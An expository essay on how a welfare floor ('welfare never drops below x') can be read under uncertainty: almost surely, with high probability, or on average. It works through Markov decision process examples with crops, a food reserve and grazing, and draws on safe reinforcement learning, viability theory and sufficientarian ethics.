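# Three readings of an ethical threshold: almost-sure, probabilistic and expected satisfaction

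## A welfare floor, a chance process and three ways to read "never"

A welfare floor is a level x that someone's welfare should not drop below. Welfare here means how well a life is going for the person living it, on a numerical scale. A poverty line is a welfare floor when a government commits to keeping every household above it. Some moral philosophers defend a floor at the level where a person has enough.

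When the result of every option is certain, an option meets the floor if it leaves welfare at or above x. When chance is involved, most options have several possible outcomes, some above the floor and some below it, so the rule "welfare never drops below x" no longer separates the acceptable options from the rest. The standard must also specify how firmly the floor has to hold. It might have to hold with probability one (the almost-sure reading), with at least some stated probability such as 95% (the high-probability reading), or only on average (the expectation reading). The best course of action can differ between these readings, even when the floor and the facts are the same.

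### States, actions, policies and runs

Stating the difference exactly requires a model of repeated decisions under chance. The usual one is the Markov decision process, which is used in operations research and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards how to act. At each step, the process is in a state, which describes the current situation, and the decision-maker chooses an action. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state for each state and action. The number of steps is the horizon, H.

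*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) describes such a process. It starts in a fixed state and lasts H steps. At each step, the decision-maker chooses an action, possibly by lottery, based on everything that has happened so far. Chance then determines what the action yields and which state comes next. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible record of events up to a given step. "Plant the usual crop until the first bad harvest, then switch" is a policy, and so is "do the same thing every year". A run is the complete record from the first step to the last. One policy can produce many different runs, and the policy and the process together determine how probable each run is.

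The number Wₜ represents welfare at step t. The simplest case is one person's welfare in year t, because with many people it also matters who falls below the floor and whether they fall together. A violation is a step at which Wₜ is below the floor x. In McMahan and Zhu's model, each step has a reward and a cost. The decision-maker tries to maximise the expected total reward while keeping the running total of costs within a budget. A floor fits this model if welfare is the reward, each violation has a cost of 1 and the budget is zero.

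Their example is a car on a long journey. The fuel burned on each road is the cost, the tank's capacity is the budget, and a filling station is a negative cost. A route that leaves enough fuel on average doesn't help a driver who runs out halfway, because "a car cannot run on expected or future gas".

### The three readings as formulas

In probability theory, "welfare never drops below x" describes an event, the set of all runs in which Wₜ ≥ x at every step t from 1 to H. A single violation at any step puts the run outside this set. Anyone with the record of a finished run can determine whether the floor held. Before the run begins, there is only a probability that it will hold, and "never" does not specify how high that probability must be.

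Writing P for probability and E for the average over runs, with each run counting in proportion to its probability, the three readings are:

- almost-sure: P(Wₜ ≥ x for every t = 1, …, H) = 1
- high-probability: P(Wₜ ≥ x for every t = 1, …, H) ≥ 1 − δ
- expectation: E[Wₜ] ≥ x for every t = 1, …, H

The tolerance δ is the largest probability of violation that the high-probability reading allows. Engineers call a condition of this form a chance constraint. Setting δ to zero gives the almost-sure reading, so these two readings differ only in the number on the right-hand side. The expectation reading is a different kind of condition because its formula does not contain the event. It requires the average of Wₜ to stay above the floor, and that average may be a level of welfare that nobody ever experiences. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that this is a reading of "never" at all.

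The expectation reading is nonetheless a common way to write a safety requirement. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven formulations that researchers use. All seven maximize expected reward and differ only in the constraint. Three bound an expectation, one bounds the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state, and three require safety with probability one. The survey describes a bound on expected total cost as one of the most popular, and gives as a reason that expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward, so methods that handle one also handle the other. For a welfare floor, such a bound might be "no more than one violation per decade on average". This is also an expectation reading, but it averages violations, while the formula above averages welfare. Choosing which quantity to average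 can matter as much as choosing the reading.

### Three policies and one floor

Suppose the floor is 50, the horizon is ten years, and each year's outcome is independent of the others. Policy A gives a welfare of 52 every year. Policy B gives 70 with probability 0.995 and 40 with probability 0.005 each year. Policy C gives 95 with probability 0.7 and 20 with probability 0.3 each year. A farmer faces a similar choice when picking one crop for the decade from three options: a hardy crop that never fails, a good one that fails on average one year in two hundred, and a lucrative one that fails on average three years in ten.

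The decision process has one state and three actions, and each policy repeats the same action ten times. The yearly mean is 0.995 × 70 + 0.005 × 40 = 69.85 for B and 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 20 = 72.5 for C. Because the years are independent, the chance of a run without any violation is the chance of a year without one, raised to the tenth power. That is 0.995¹⁰, or about 0.951, for B and 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, for C.

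| Policy | Welfare in a year | Yearly mean | Chance of a run without violation | Average number of violations in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 52 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 70, or 40 with probability 0.005 | 69.85 | 0.951 | 0.05 |
| C | 95, or 20 with probability 0.3 | 72.5 | 0.028 | 3 |

Policy A has one possible run. Policy B has 1,024, since each of the ten years can be good or bad, but 11 of them account for nearly all the probability. The run of ten good years has probability 0.951, and the ten runs with exactly one bad year have a combined probability of 0.048.

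Suppose the farmer wants the highest mean welfare that respects the floor. Under the almost-sure reading, only A qualifies, so the farmer lives at 52, giving up almost 18 points a year compared with B to rule out a 4.9% chance of at least one year at 40. Under the high-probability reading with a tolerance of 5%, A and B both qualify, and B has the higher mean. Under the reading "mean welfare at least 50", all three qualify and C has the highest mean, although 97 of every 100 runs of C contain a violation and the average run includes three years at 20. The farmer's calculations are correct in all three cases, and the floor, the probabilities and the aim are the same in each.

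B only narrowly qualifies. With a tolerance of 4%, it fails and the farmer returns to A. A longer horizon also disqualifies B, whose chance of no violations falls to 0.946 over eleven years and 0.61 over a century. Neither A's certainty nor C's mean depends on the number of years, so in this example the horizon matters only to the high-probability reading, where "95% safe" means little without a stated period. If the farmer instead caps the average number of violations at one per decade, C is ruled out and B is best, so an expectation reading need not be the lenient one.

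### What a complete standard has to name

In ecological economics, Baumgärtner and Quaas (2007) set out a floor standard with explicit parts in *Ecological-economic viability as a criterion of strong sustainability under uncertainty*. They wanted a usable version of the principle that natural and economic stocks should be conserved separately. They call a project viable if every stock and service on a chosen list stays at or above its own threshold, with at least a chosen probability, at all times up to a chosen horizon. Their application is livestock grazing on dry rangeland with unpredictable rain, where a farmer decides how much pasture to rest in wet years. A strategy might count as viable if the plants' reserve biomass reaches 1,000 units with probability 0.7 and the farmer's income reaches 350 with probability 0.7, or 0.5 on a laxer standard. They compare horizons from one to a hundred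 years, and treat the list, thresholds, probabilities and horizon as normative decisions that ecology cannot settle. An endless horizon is possible in principle, but they warn that the chance of staying above the thresholds may then fall to zero for most or all projects.

They also point out that viability is an *ex ante* criterion, which judges a project by its prospects before chance has acted, whereas an *ex post* criterion would judge the outcome. A viable project can still turn out badly, and an unviable one can stay safe to the end by luck. For example, a farmer who chose crop B and had a bad harvest in year four still chose a policy that met the 95% standard, and crop C is not a safe policy just because a few of its runs stay clear of the floor.

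Their formula differs from "never" in that it bounds the probability of a violation at each time separately, not the probability of a violation at any point in the run. Policy C, for example, keeps welfare above 50 with probability 0.7 in any given year, so it passes a 70% standard year by year, but its chance of getting through the decade without a violation is under 3%. To capture "never", "for every t" has to go inside the probability, as it does in the formulas above. The almost-sure reading avoids this problem because if each of finitely many years is safe with probability one, so is the whole run.

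### Where floors come from, and why they come without a reading

One source of floors is sufficientarianism, the view that justice is chiefly a matter of everyone having enough. Harry Frankfurt gave it its modern form in 1987, arguing against the idea that people should have the same. *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025) defines the sufficiency threshold as the level of utility at which a person has enough, and compares it to a poverty line. In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003), Crisp bases the threshold on the compassion that an impartial spectator feels for people who are badly off, which stops once a life is good enough. Benefits to people below the threshold therefore take absolute priority over benefits to people above it. Knight, a critic, likewise describes the standard version of the view as putting the goal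 of providing enough lexically before other distributive goals, so no gain in those goals can make up for a loss in sufficiency.

Crisp also asked whether a person has enough at a moment or over a whole life, which bears on what Wₜ should measure. He imagined a rich woman whose life as a whole has gone splendidly but who is dying in pain over several days. He thought compassion favours relieving her pain over giving a small lasting benefit to someone poorer. But he would give a spare cinema ticket to a person who is always badly off before a rich one with a bad headache. He concluded that both assessments are necessary. A floor on Wₜ at every step captures the momentary one. If the farmer's floor of 50 applied instead to average welfare over the decade, it would be broken only when at least seven of the ten years were bad. Policy C, which almost always breaks the yearly floor, would satisfy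 this ten-year floor with a probability of about 0.989.

Absolutists also set standards with "never" in them, because they hold that certain kinds of action are wrong whatever the consequences. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, cites Immanuel Kant on breaking promises, Elizabeth Anscombe on knowingly punishing the innocent, and Robert Nozick, apparently, on violating people's rights against coercion. A violation is now a forbidden act rather than a bad year, but the standard has the same gap. The rule that a court must never punish an innocent person does not specify what to do with a defendant who is very probably guilty.

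Philosophers mostly worked out these views for cases without risk. Crisp's examples are tables of groups with fixed levels of welfare and no probabilities. In one, the choice is between raising ten poor people from 1 to 51 and giving a chocolate to each of 15,000 rich people at 98. Adler and colleagues observe that sufficientarians have traditionally paid little attention to risk. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, made the same complaint about moral philosophy as a whole, which in his view "still lives in a Newtonian world". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* still counts constraints on action among the considerations that are hard to fit into a theory of such decisions.

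We cannot tell from cases without risk which reading an author had in mind. If each Wₜ is a fixed number, the probability that the floor holds throughout is either one or zero, and the average of Wₜ is Wₜ itself. All three conditions then require every Wₜ to be at least x (for any tolerance below 100%). A steady 52 therefore passes under all three readings, while a steady 49 fails. Hansson argued more generally that one set of preferences over riskless outcomes can be compatible with several conflicting sets of preferences over gambles. He was rejecting decision theorists' usual assumption that the values of riskless outcomes, together with the probabilities, determine the value of a gamble between them.

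So the reading has to come from somewhere else, and those who have proposed readings consider different options. For sufficiency, Adler and colleagues contrast the insufficiency of a person's expected welfare, which is zero for C, with the expected insufficiency of the resulting welfare, which averages nine points a year for C. For prohibitions, Huemer considers three kinds of ban. One applies at any positive probability of a forbidden act, which corresponds to the almost-sure reading. Another applies above some threshold between zero and certainty, which corresponds to the high-probability reading. The last applies only when the forbidden act is certain, and is laxer than the other two, since it would not exclude even C. Huemer does not list averaging, and an absolutist could hardly accept it, because a large enough benefit in some runs can make up for a forbidden act in others.

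## Holding with probability one

The almost-sure reading allows violations that have probability zero, so it can differ from the stricter demand that no possible run contain a violation. Computer scientists who verify control systems call the stricter condition "sure". In *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Berthon, Randour and Raskin, 2017), a property is sure if some policy secures it on every run the policy can produce, and almost sure if some policy gives it probability one. The definition of "sure" doesn't depend on probabilities, so the policy must work even if an opponent, rather than chance, picks among the outcomes that can occur.

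### Where the two conditions agree and where they part

In a process with finitely many states and actions, a welfare floor holds with probability one exactly when no possible run violates it. A run is possible if each of its steps has positive probability under the policy. Suppose a possible run violates the floor at step t. The record of that run up to step t consists of finitely many choices and chance events, and its probability is the product of theirs, which is positive. Every run that begins with this record contains the violation, so the probability of a violation is also positive. Conversely, if no possible run violates the floor, the probability of a violation is zero.

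Crop B from the farmer's example fails one year in two hundred, so the probability that it first fails in year four is 0.995³ × 0.005, or about 0.0049. The proof also works without a finite horizon, because a violation in an endless run still happens at some particular step. But it requires each possible outcome to have a positive probability, so Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, equate the two conditions when the possible scenarios can be listed one by one and each has a positive probability. Rainfall measured on a continuous scale doesn't meet this requirement, because any exact amount has probability zero.

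The proof also fails for standards that no finite record can violate, such as "welfare always recovers eventually". Suppose someone's welfare has dropped below the floor and recovers the first year a fair coin lands heads. The chance that it is still below the floor after n years is (1/2)ⁿ, which tends to zero, so recovery has probability one. But no toss rules out another tail, so an endless series of tails is possible, and recovery is almost sure but not sure. However long the bad spell has lasted, the record so far is compatible with recovery next year, so there is no step t from which the proof could start.

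Some policies make use of this gap. In an example by Berthon and colleagues, a controller can try a move that succeeds half the time or use a fallback. In simplified terms, the two requirements are that successes or fallbacks keep occurring forever and that the controller uses the fallback only finitely often. In round i, the policy tries the move often enough to bring the chance of total failure below 2⁻ⁱ, and if every try fails, it uses the fallback once. Every round then ends in a success or a fallback, so the first requirement holds surely. The failure probabilities of all the rounds have a finite sum, so the second holds with probability one, though no policy meets both requirements surely.

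### Possible transitions and likely ones

The proof for the floor used only the fact that certain probabilities were positive, not how large they were. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) recalls the general result that, in a finite process, the states from which some policy can hold a floor almost surely depend only on which transitions are possible. The same is true of reaching a target almost surely. In probabilistic model checking, where a program checks a random system against a logical specification, this means that some questions can be answered without knowing the transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) uses the same idea to introduce its method, starting with a learner who knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities.

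The almost-sure reading doesn't require an accurate estimate of how often a crop fails. Crop B violates the standard whether it fails one year in two hundred or every other year. But the verdict changes abruptly at a failure rate of zero, so a crop that fails once in a billion years violates the standard just as Crop B does, and only a crop that never fails meets it.

An example from Doyen and De Lara shows that more frequent shocks can make the standard attainable. A system must stay at position −1, 0 or 1. At each step, the controller has to move it by one in either direction, and then a shock pushes it up by one with probability p, pushes it down by one with probability p, or leaves it alone. At 0, a shock in the same direction as the move carries the system out of bounds. At either edge, the controller can move back to 0, and then no shock carries it out. But if there is no shock, the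 system is left at 0, so the edges are unsafe as well. This is true for every p above zero and below one half. When p is exactly one half, every step brings a shock, so a system that starts at an edge lands on an edge every time and stays within bounds for ever.

With p at 1%, the best policy from position 0 keeps the system in bounds for 40 steps with a probability of about 0.82. (Doyen and De Lara give 0.67, calculated from a matrix that keeps the system at 0 in quiet steps, although their own rule moves it to an edge.) Under the almost-sure reading, all that matters is that this probability is below one.

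### The safe-set algorithm

The reasoning about positions 0 and ±1 generalises to a short algorithm for any finite process:

1. Put every state at or above the floor into a set.
2. Delete each state in which no action keeps every possible successor inside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

The algorithm must stop, since each round but the last deletes at least one state. From any state that remains, the decision-maker can always pick an action whose possible successors all remain too, and so never go below the floor. From a deleted state, every action has some chance of leading either below the floor or to a state deleted in an earlier round. By induction on the rounds, every policy that starts from a deleted state has a positive probability of going below the floor.

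After k rounds, the set contains exactly the states from which a policy can hold the floor now and for k more steps. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) describes the final set as the limit of a shrinking sequence, reached once the sequence stops changing. In graph theory, the deleted states and those below the floor together form an "attractor", the region from which an opponent can force a visit to a target. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) states that everything outside any attractor forms a closed set, which the opponent cannot force the play to leave.

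Economists who study sustainability call the final set a viability kernel, a term from the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, whose *Viability Theory* appeared in 1991. De Lara, Martinet and Doyen (2010), in *Risque et durabilité*, define the kernel for a world without chance as the set of all starting states from which some sequence of decisions satisfies every constraint at all times, such as a minimum fish stock and a minimum catch. When the model includes chance, the "robust" kernel requires a policy that satisfies the constraints in every scenario. The algorithm computes this robust kernel.

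### A food reserve

Suppose a village stores food in units, each enough for one year. Every year the villagers eat one unit, and then the harvest comes in. A good harvest adds two units and a bad one adds none, so the reserve rises by one in a good year and falls by one in a bad year. The store holds at most ten units and any excess spoils, so a good harvest leaves a full reserve unchanged. The state is the number of units in store at the start of the year, and a year that starts with an empty store is a violation.

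The algorithm starts with levels 1 to 10. In the first round it deletes level 1, because a bad harvest leads to level 0. In the second round it deletes level 2, because a bad harvest leads to level 1, which is no longer in the set. Each round removes the lowest level left, and after ten rounds the set is empty. This result does not depend on how often bad harvests occur. If one harvest in a thousand is bad, independently of the others, a full store runs out after ten years with probability 10⁻³⁰, but the algorithm still deletes level 10.

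Suppose the villagers can also order an emergency import of one unit, which always arrives before the next year starts. At level 1, they eat their last unit, the import replaces it, and the next year starts with at least one unit whatever the harvest. Level 1 therefore stays in the set after the first round, as does every level above it, and the algorithm stops with all ten levels in the set. It also identifies the safe actions at each level. The villagers must import at level 1 but can decide freely at higher levels, for instance by comparing costs. If they start with a full store and import only when they must, they will see at least nine bad harvests before the first order. But if one import in a million fails to arrive, and this can happen in a bad year, the set is empty again.

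The algorithm can also handle an almost-sure limit on accumulated cost, another constraint in the survey by Wachi and colleagues, if the state records how much of the budget has been used.

"Always recovers eventually" needs a different test. *Faster Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Low Treewidth* (2013) shows that a policy can reach a target almost surely from every state in a set if it can always stay in the set and every state has a path to the target within it. The village passes this test without any imports, however rare good harvests are, because one good harvest ends a famine. If only one harvest in a thousand is good, the average famine lasts a thousand years, but the village still recovers with probability one. The almost-sure reading is therefore a very weak requirement for recovery, although it is an extremely strict one for the floor.

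### Floors that no policy can hold

The final set may be empty, or it may exclude the decision-maker's starting state. Baumgärtner and Quaas think this is the normal case, writing that a requirement to stay above a threshold "can simply not be met at 100% certainty under conditions of uncertainty". This is too strong as a general claim, because crop A and the guaranteed import both hold a floor with certainty in models that contain chance. But it is true of their own grazing model, where yearly rainfall follows a log-normal distribution and so can come arbitrarily close to zero.

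In the model, the year's grass equals 1.2 times rainfall times the plants' reserve biomass, which starts at 2,400, and the farmer's income cannot exceed the year's grass. Meeting the income floor of 350 in the first year therefore requires rainfall of at least 0.12, about a tenth of the average. Rainfall has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.7, and the probability that it is lower than 0.12 is about 4 in 100,000. Resting the pasture differently doesn't change this probability, so no policy meets the income floor almost surely, even for one year.

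One reply is to use a bounded horizon. Over an endless horizon, the probability of a violation is often one, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) also points out. The village without imports, for example, will sooner or later have ten bad harvests in a row. But over ten years, a full store keeps it at or above the floor on every possible run. The bounded horizon helps here because only a long series of bad harvests can empty the store. It doesn't help with crop B or the grazing farm, where a single bad year is enough to cause a violation.

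Another reply is to lower the floor. In *On the set of robust sustainable thresholds for uncertain control systems*, Gajardo, Hermosilla and Picarelli (2021) fix the starting state and look for all the thresholds that some plan can maintain in every scenario, whereas the usual approach fixes the thresholds and looks for safe starting states. A plan that can maintain a threshold can maintain any lower one, so the boundary of this set is enough to describe it. They regard a small set as a sign that the starting state is vulnerable. In the farmer's case, crop A can hold any floor up to 52, crop B any floor up to 40 and crop C any floor up to 20, so 52 is the highest floor available. Choosing the highest floor that can be held with probability one means choosing the option with the best worst case, the rule decision theorists call maximin.

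Lowering the floor is less attractive if the original level had a good justification, such as the amount of food a person needs. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) considers a lake polluted by farming, and finds starting states from which even the most severe controls cannot keep both the lake and the farms within their limits. It suggests either redefining the problem or studying resilience, which concerns the return to acceptable states after leaving them. Martinet, Thébaud and Doyen (2006), in *Recovering viable fisheries*, take the second approach. Their fishery starts outside the desired levels, so it has already failed to meet "never below", and they analyse the paths that lead back.

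### Ranking the policies that fail

The almost-sure reading divides policies into those that pass and those that fail, but does not rank the policies within each group. A policy with a violation probability of 0.001 fails, and so does one with a violation probability of 0.9. If no policy passes, this reading gives no reason to prefer the policy with the lower probability.

Under the almost-sure reading, food stocks fail the threshold whether they are certain to run out or have only a tiny chance of doing so. Townsend (1977), in *The Eventual Failure of Price Fixing Schemes*, models a government that fixes the relative price of two goods by trading from its own stocks. He proves that the stocks run out in finite time with probability one, whatever the price and however large the initial stocks. At the price that suits average supplies, the stocks move like a random walk without a trend, which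 eventually reaches every level. By contrast, if the village's store had unlimited room and one harvest in a thousand were bad, its reserve would tend to grow, and starting from ten units, the chance of ever running out would be about 10⁻³⁰.

De Lara and colleagues respond to a related complaint by economists, that viability theory gives all viable paths the same value. They reply that a planner can use some other criterion to choose among the viable paths. When chance is involved, a planner can also rank policies by the probability that every constraint holds throughout, and can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. For a single floor, let V(t, s) be the highest attainable probability of holding the floor from step t onwards, starting in state s. If s is below the floor, V(t, s) is zero. Otherwise, it is one at the last step, and at earlier steps it is the largest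 average of V(t + 1, s′) that any action gives, where s′ is the next state. For the same horizon, the safe-set algorithm keeps exactly the states where V equals one. Maximising V therefore selects an almost-sure policy where one exists and the least risky policy where none does.

Engineers build the same fallback into "shields", programs that block an agent's dangerous actions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a shield that divides the chance of avoiding harm after each action by the best chance available in the current state, and blocks the action if the ratio is below a threshold λ. At λ = 1, only the safest actions remain. The shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) switches to this setting when no action meets its usual threshold, so the agent always has at least one action left.

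Another possible fallback, besides the probability of a clean run, is the minimal time of crisis, which De Lara and colleagues describe for cases without chance. It is the smallest number of periods in which some constraint fails. Averaged over runs, this count can reverse the ranking given by the probability of a clean run. Suppose one policy has a 10% chance of ten bad years and is otherwise safe, while another has a 50% chance of a single bad year. The first is more likely to avoid any violation, but it averages one bad year per run, while the second averages half a bad year.

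Maximising the probability can also recommend desperate gambles. De Lara and colleagues cite a story by Dubins and Savage about a gambler who has $1,000, needs $10,000 by morning, and has no use for anything less. The gambler should risk everything, although even at fair odds the chance of success is at most one in ten. This is sensible if smaller sums are worthless, but much less so for a welfare floor, because a person just below the floor is still far better off than a person with nothing. Anyone who adopts this fallback also accepts that differences in probability matter below one, and then has to explain why the step from 0.999 to 1 should take priority over everything else.

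### Possible according to which model?

The algorithm works on a list of possible transitions that somebody has drawn up. The village's import always arrives because the model contains no transition in which a ship sinks or a supplier goes bankrupt. With such a transition added, however improbable, the safe set is empty, even though nothing about the village has changed. The indifference to exact probabilities that protects the reading from bad estimates thus makes it very sensitive to omissions. (Some critics of absolute prohibitions go further and object that certainty is never available outside a model.)

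A planner can respond by stating the model as part of the standard, as Gajardo and colleagues do when they define a sustainable threshold relative to a given set of scenarios. For the village, the full claim would be that the reserve never runs out if imports arrive and each harvest is either good or bad as described. Others can then dispute these assumptions. On the grazing farm, if the model excluded rainfall below 0.13, the farmer could be certain of an income of 350 in the first year, as long as they rested no pasture when rain was scarce. Whether a farmer may ignore worse droughts is a separate judgement. The almost-sure reading cannot settle it, because it makes no allowance for events that are possible but too improbable to count.

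## Holding with high probability

The high-probability reading makes such an allowance, and the tolerance δ sets its size. With a tolerance of 5%, the grazing farmer can disregard the 4-in-100,000 risk of a ruinous drought in the first year. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, describe safety on every possible run as ideal but so ambitious that they settle for high probability.

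### Joint and per-step constraints

This reading is a joint chance constraint, because a single probability covers all the years together. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) traces the joint form to work by Miller and Wagner in 1965. A per-step constraint gives each year its own tolerance and so allows far more risk in total. This is how crop C could pass a 70% standard every year and still almost never get through a decade without failing.

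Joint constraints are harder to work with, and Wachi and colleagues report that most research approximates them. The usual approximation relies on Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Ten yearly risks of 0.5% therefore give at most a 5% chance of any violation, whether or not the years are independent. The sum is also the average number of violations, so this method replaces the joint constraint with a stricter bound on an expectation. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a model for estimating and regulating AI risk, uses this method to divide its total tolerance equally among three components of risk and T future steps. It describes the equal split as easy to apply but not necessarily efficient.

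The approximation greatly overstates the joint risk when bad years occur together. Suppose a crop has a 4% chance of catching a blight that stays in the soil and ruins all ten harvests, and is otherwise safe. Its joint risk is 4%, which is within the 5% limit. But the risk in each year is also 4%, so the yearly risks add up to 40%, and the crop fails the test based on Boole's inequality.

Per-step constraints also come in two versions. Baumgärtner and Quaas calculate each year's probability at the outset. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, describe a version that uses the probability for the next step given the current state, whatever that state is. The second version is stricter, because a low risk in one possible future can't offset a high risk in another.

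### The effect of the horizon

Crop B's chance of at least one violation rises from 4.9% over ten years to 39.4% over a hundred and 99.3% over a thousand. It approaches 100% as the number of years grows, as it does for any fixed yearly risk above zero. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) write in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that the probability of staying safe over an endless run is zero under mild assumptions, and that per-step constraints are therefore especially popular for endless tasks.

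To meet a joint tolerance over an unlimited horizon, the yearly risk on runs that are still free of violations has to shrink towards zero fast enough. If the risk is 2.5% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total cannot exceed 5%. If it is instead 1 in 200 in the first year, 1 in 201 in the second, 1 in 202 in the third, and so on, it still tends to zero, but too slowly. If the years are independent, the chance of no violation in the first n years is then 199/(199 + n), which also tends to zero.

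Cordiano and colleagues require that the probabilities of the first violation coming in year one, in year two, and so on add up to no more than δ. For crop B they add up to one. A system can meet the condition even if there is no limit on the size of a single shock, for example if the policy steers it towards a safe resting point and the shocks become weaker as it gets closer. The village with an unlimited store and very rare bad harvests also meets it, because its yearly risk falls as its reserve grows. The village fails the almost-sure reading, but its risk of ever having a violation is within any tolerance that a planner is likely to choose.

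A planner can also let the allowance grow with time. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) bounds the probability of a collision up to time T by a fixed amount plus an amount for each step. Designers can set the fixed amount to zero to limit the risk per million steps, or set the amount per step to zero to limit the total risk of a task. With no fixed amount and 0.5% per year, crop B meets the bound over every horizon, but the bound reaches 100% after 200 years and then excludes nothing.

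### Depth and aftermath

A run fails the standard whether welfare drops to 49 or to −1,000. Suppose a new crop, D, gives 80 in a good year and −1,000 with probability 0.005. Its chance of a violation over ten years is 4.9%, the same as crop B's. Its yearly mean is 0.995 × 80 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 74.6, compared with 69.85 for B. The catastrophe takes only five points off D's mean, so a farmer who maximises mean welfare and tolerates a 5% chance of a violation will plant D. McMahan and Zhu prove that optimal policies under chance constraints can overshoot a limit on accumulated cost by any amount.

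After the first violation, further ones make no difference either, because the run has already failed. The farmer can exploit this by planting B until the first bad year and C from then on. The chance of a violation is still 4.9%, and mean welfare rises slightly because C gives higher welfare on average. But if the first harvest fails, the farmer plants C for the remaining nine years and can expect 2.7 more bad years, each at a welfare of 20.

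Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues found the same behaviour in policies they computed. They add a variable to the state that records whether the run is still free of violations. After a violation, the optimal policy only minimises cost. In one simulation, a vehicle had to stay out of a restricted area with probability 0.9. Under the optimal policy, a vehicle that had entered the area kept driving through it. Under a second policy, which was penalised for every step inside the area, the vehicle left as fast as possible. Both policies had a 0.9 probability of keeping the vehicle out, but the optimal one had a lower average cost, 7,260 against 7,580.

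The second application is a fishery, where the stock has to stay at 13 units or more for 100 periods with a probability of at least 75%. A stock below 13 units has almost no chance of recovering. When the stock is at high risk, the optimal policy is to try to catch whatever remains.

### Using up the tolerance on purpose

Suppose crop B is no longer available. Crop A never violates the floor, and crop C violates it in 97% of decades. The farmer uses a lottery to choose one crop for all ten years, C with probability 0.05 and A otherwise. The probability of a violation is 0.05 × 0.972, or 0.0486, which is within the 5% limit. Mean welfare rises from 52 to about 53. But if the lottery selects C, the farmer has to plant it knowing that a violation is almost inevitable.

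Lotteries of this kind are a standard feature of optimal policies. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues prove that a planner needs to mix at most two fixed policies, choosing between them with a single lottery at the start. They warn that a controller may then fail on purpose to reduce its average cost, which they consider controversial for many applications. In their view, the joint constraint suits tasks that restart repeatedly from the same state and in which the constraint no longer matters once broken, but a farmer's life doesn't fit that description.

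Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) also found deliberate failure in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. They simulated a delivery robot that had to reach a target with a probability of at least 0.6 while using as little effort as possible. Under the standard constraint, the robot sometimes gave up and stayed close to where it started. In the simplest of four environments, the average effort was 0.96 in failed runs and 16.38 in successful ones. Raising the required probability made the robot give up less often, but it still sometimes did.

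How much of the tolerance a policy uses depends on how much safer behaviour raises its costs. In a navigation experiment in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026), the contact rate was 0.307 without a constraint. It fell to 0.268 with a risk budget of 0.30 and to 0.011 with a budget of 0.02, while the average cost of a journey rose from 22.41 to 33.99 as the budget shrank. A policy can thus use a tolerance meant as a margin for bad luck to lower its costs.

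Crop B and the lottery between A and C both have a violation probability of about 4.9%. Crop B does well in almost every year, whereas the lottery makes failure almost certain in one decade in twenty, on average. Someone may object only to the lottery, but the joint probability gives no grounds for treating the two differently.

### Reassessment over time

The probability of a violation also depends on when someone calculates it. Suppose the farmer plants A for nine years and then plants C in the tenth if the spring is unusually wet, which happens one year in six and has no effect on the harvest. The chance of a violation is 1/6 × 0.3, or 5%, when calculated in year one, so the policy passes, but it is 30% when calculated in the wet spring of year ten. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) note in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* that a constraint imposed at the start may become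 unreasonably loose in states that the policy is unlikely to reach.

The farmer could instead apply the 5% tolerance afresh each year to the time that remains. But after nine years of B without a violation, this would allow a 5% risk in the tenth year. Calculated from the start, a plan to take that risk has a 9.2% chance of a violation. If the farmer took a 5% risk every year, the chance of a violation over the ten years would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

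A constraint applied from the start can also seem too strict later. Chong and colleagues discuss an example by Haviv in which, on average, at most 12.5% of steps may be bad. (This is an expectation constraint, but the same problem arises for probabilities.) With probability one half, the process enters a region where 20% of steps are bad. Otherwise, the decision-maker chooses between $10 a step and $20 a step, and 10% of steps are bad under the $20 option. Choosing $20 gives an average of 0.5 × (20% + 10%) = 15% when calculated from the start, so the constraint rules it out. Once the decision-maker reaches the choice, the average from then on is 10%, so $20 is allowed.

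Chong and colleagues show that the original policy is still optimal at the choice if the constraint there accounts for the tolerance the other branch has already used, which leaves a limit of 5%. They also take seriously the objection that a decision-maker who has reached the choice knows the bad region is no longer possible, and so has no obvious reason to be more careful because of it. But a decision-maker who drops the bad region from the calculation whenever it has been avoided will break the original limit. A standard with a tolerance must therefore specify both the period it covers and when it is assessed.

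### Repairs and their costs

The simplest way to limit how far welfare falls is to add a lower floor with a smaller tolerance. The farmer might require welfare of at least 50 with probability 0.95 and at least zero with probability one. This excludes D but not B. However, welfare of 49 still counts the same as welfare of 1, and if the lower floor has to hold almost surely, there may be no policy that satisfies it. Planners can also limit the total shortfall over the run. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) describes a probabilistic constraint on cumulative cost, which bounds the probability that the total exceeds a set amount.

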